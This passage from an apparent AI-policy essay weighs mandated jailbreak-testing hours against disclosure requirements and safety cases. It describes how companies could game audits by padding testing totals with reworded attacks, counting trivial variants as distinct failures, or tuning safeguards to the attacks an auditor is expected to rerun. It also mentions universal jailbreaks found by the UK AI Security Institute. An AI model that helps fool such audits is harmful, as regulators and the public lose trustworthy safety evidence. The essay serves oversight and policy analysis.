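If regulators required companies to report a testing total, companies might try to raise the total instead of finding more failures. A legal minimum would make this worse. Suppose a law required one million A100e hours of jailbreak testing before each release. At the lower rental price used earlier, a company could comply for about $840,000 by rewording one old attack millions of times. It would have less reason to build an attacker that found the same failures in a tenth of the time.

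The minimum would also be harder to meet for companies with fewer chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish the work in just over three hours, while a start-up with 200 would need about 66 days. Both could finish sooner with newer chips, so regulators would have to keep raising the minimum to require the same amount of work.

The EU's threshold for training has already raised a similar problem. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models, including many that were no longer among the most advanced, and urged the European Commission to update it or consider measures other than computing. The chapter also recognises more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety, and a minimum number of hours would undermine that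 principle.

Requiring companies to disclose their testing effort, without setting a minimum, would avoid some of these problems. A company that padded its total with reworded attacks would have to explain why the discovery curve was flat and nearly all the attempts used one method. It could still manipulate the other fields, for instance by counting trivial variations as distinct failures or splitting one long attempt into many short ones. An auditor could catch some of this by reading transcripts.

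Companies could also cheat outright. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests to make its diesel cars look cleaner than they were. An AI company could similarly tune its safeguards to the attacks it expected an auditor to rerun. Keeping some of those attacks secret would help, but the auditor would have to replace them as companies learned what they were.

### Safety cases

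Regulators could instead ask companies to argue that a system is safe enough, and let the companies choose the measurements that support the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

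A safety case for an AI model usually rests on one or more of three arguments: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. A search for jailbreaks mainly supports the second argument.

One of the disasters in OpenAI's threat model is a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. A safety case for GPT-5.6 might argue that the criminals most likely to attempt this lack the skills, that the model could supply those skills only if its safeguards failed throughout a long task, and that the safeguards would hold against an attacker with a stated budget. The 700,000 hours would be evidence for the last step.

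The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found would be evidence against it. OpenAI would have to explain why real attackers, without grey-box access, would need much longer, or rely on other barriers such as account bans. OpenAI's card contains many parts of this argument, but a safety case would connect them and make it harder to cite the large search without addressing the institute's jailbreaks.

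OpenAI has moved towards this approach, at least for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

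One difficulty is defining "safe enough". All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company could write a persuasive safety case around a standard chosen to suit the model. Approval, like an hours figure, could also become a target if the people writing the case looked only for evidence that supported release.

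A safety case therefore still needs an effort statement that others can check. If its argument relies on a search that found no jailbreak, reviewers need most of the template's fields to judge that argument.

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement-learning training, so they don't cover a search for jailbreaks before public release. But in November, OpenAI described separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with safety reviews between stages. Reviewers at the last stage could ask for the 15 missing entries before the company publishes its card.
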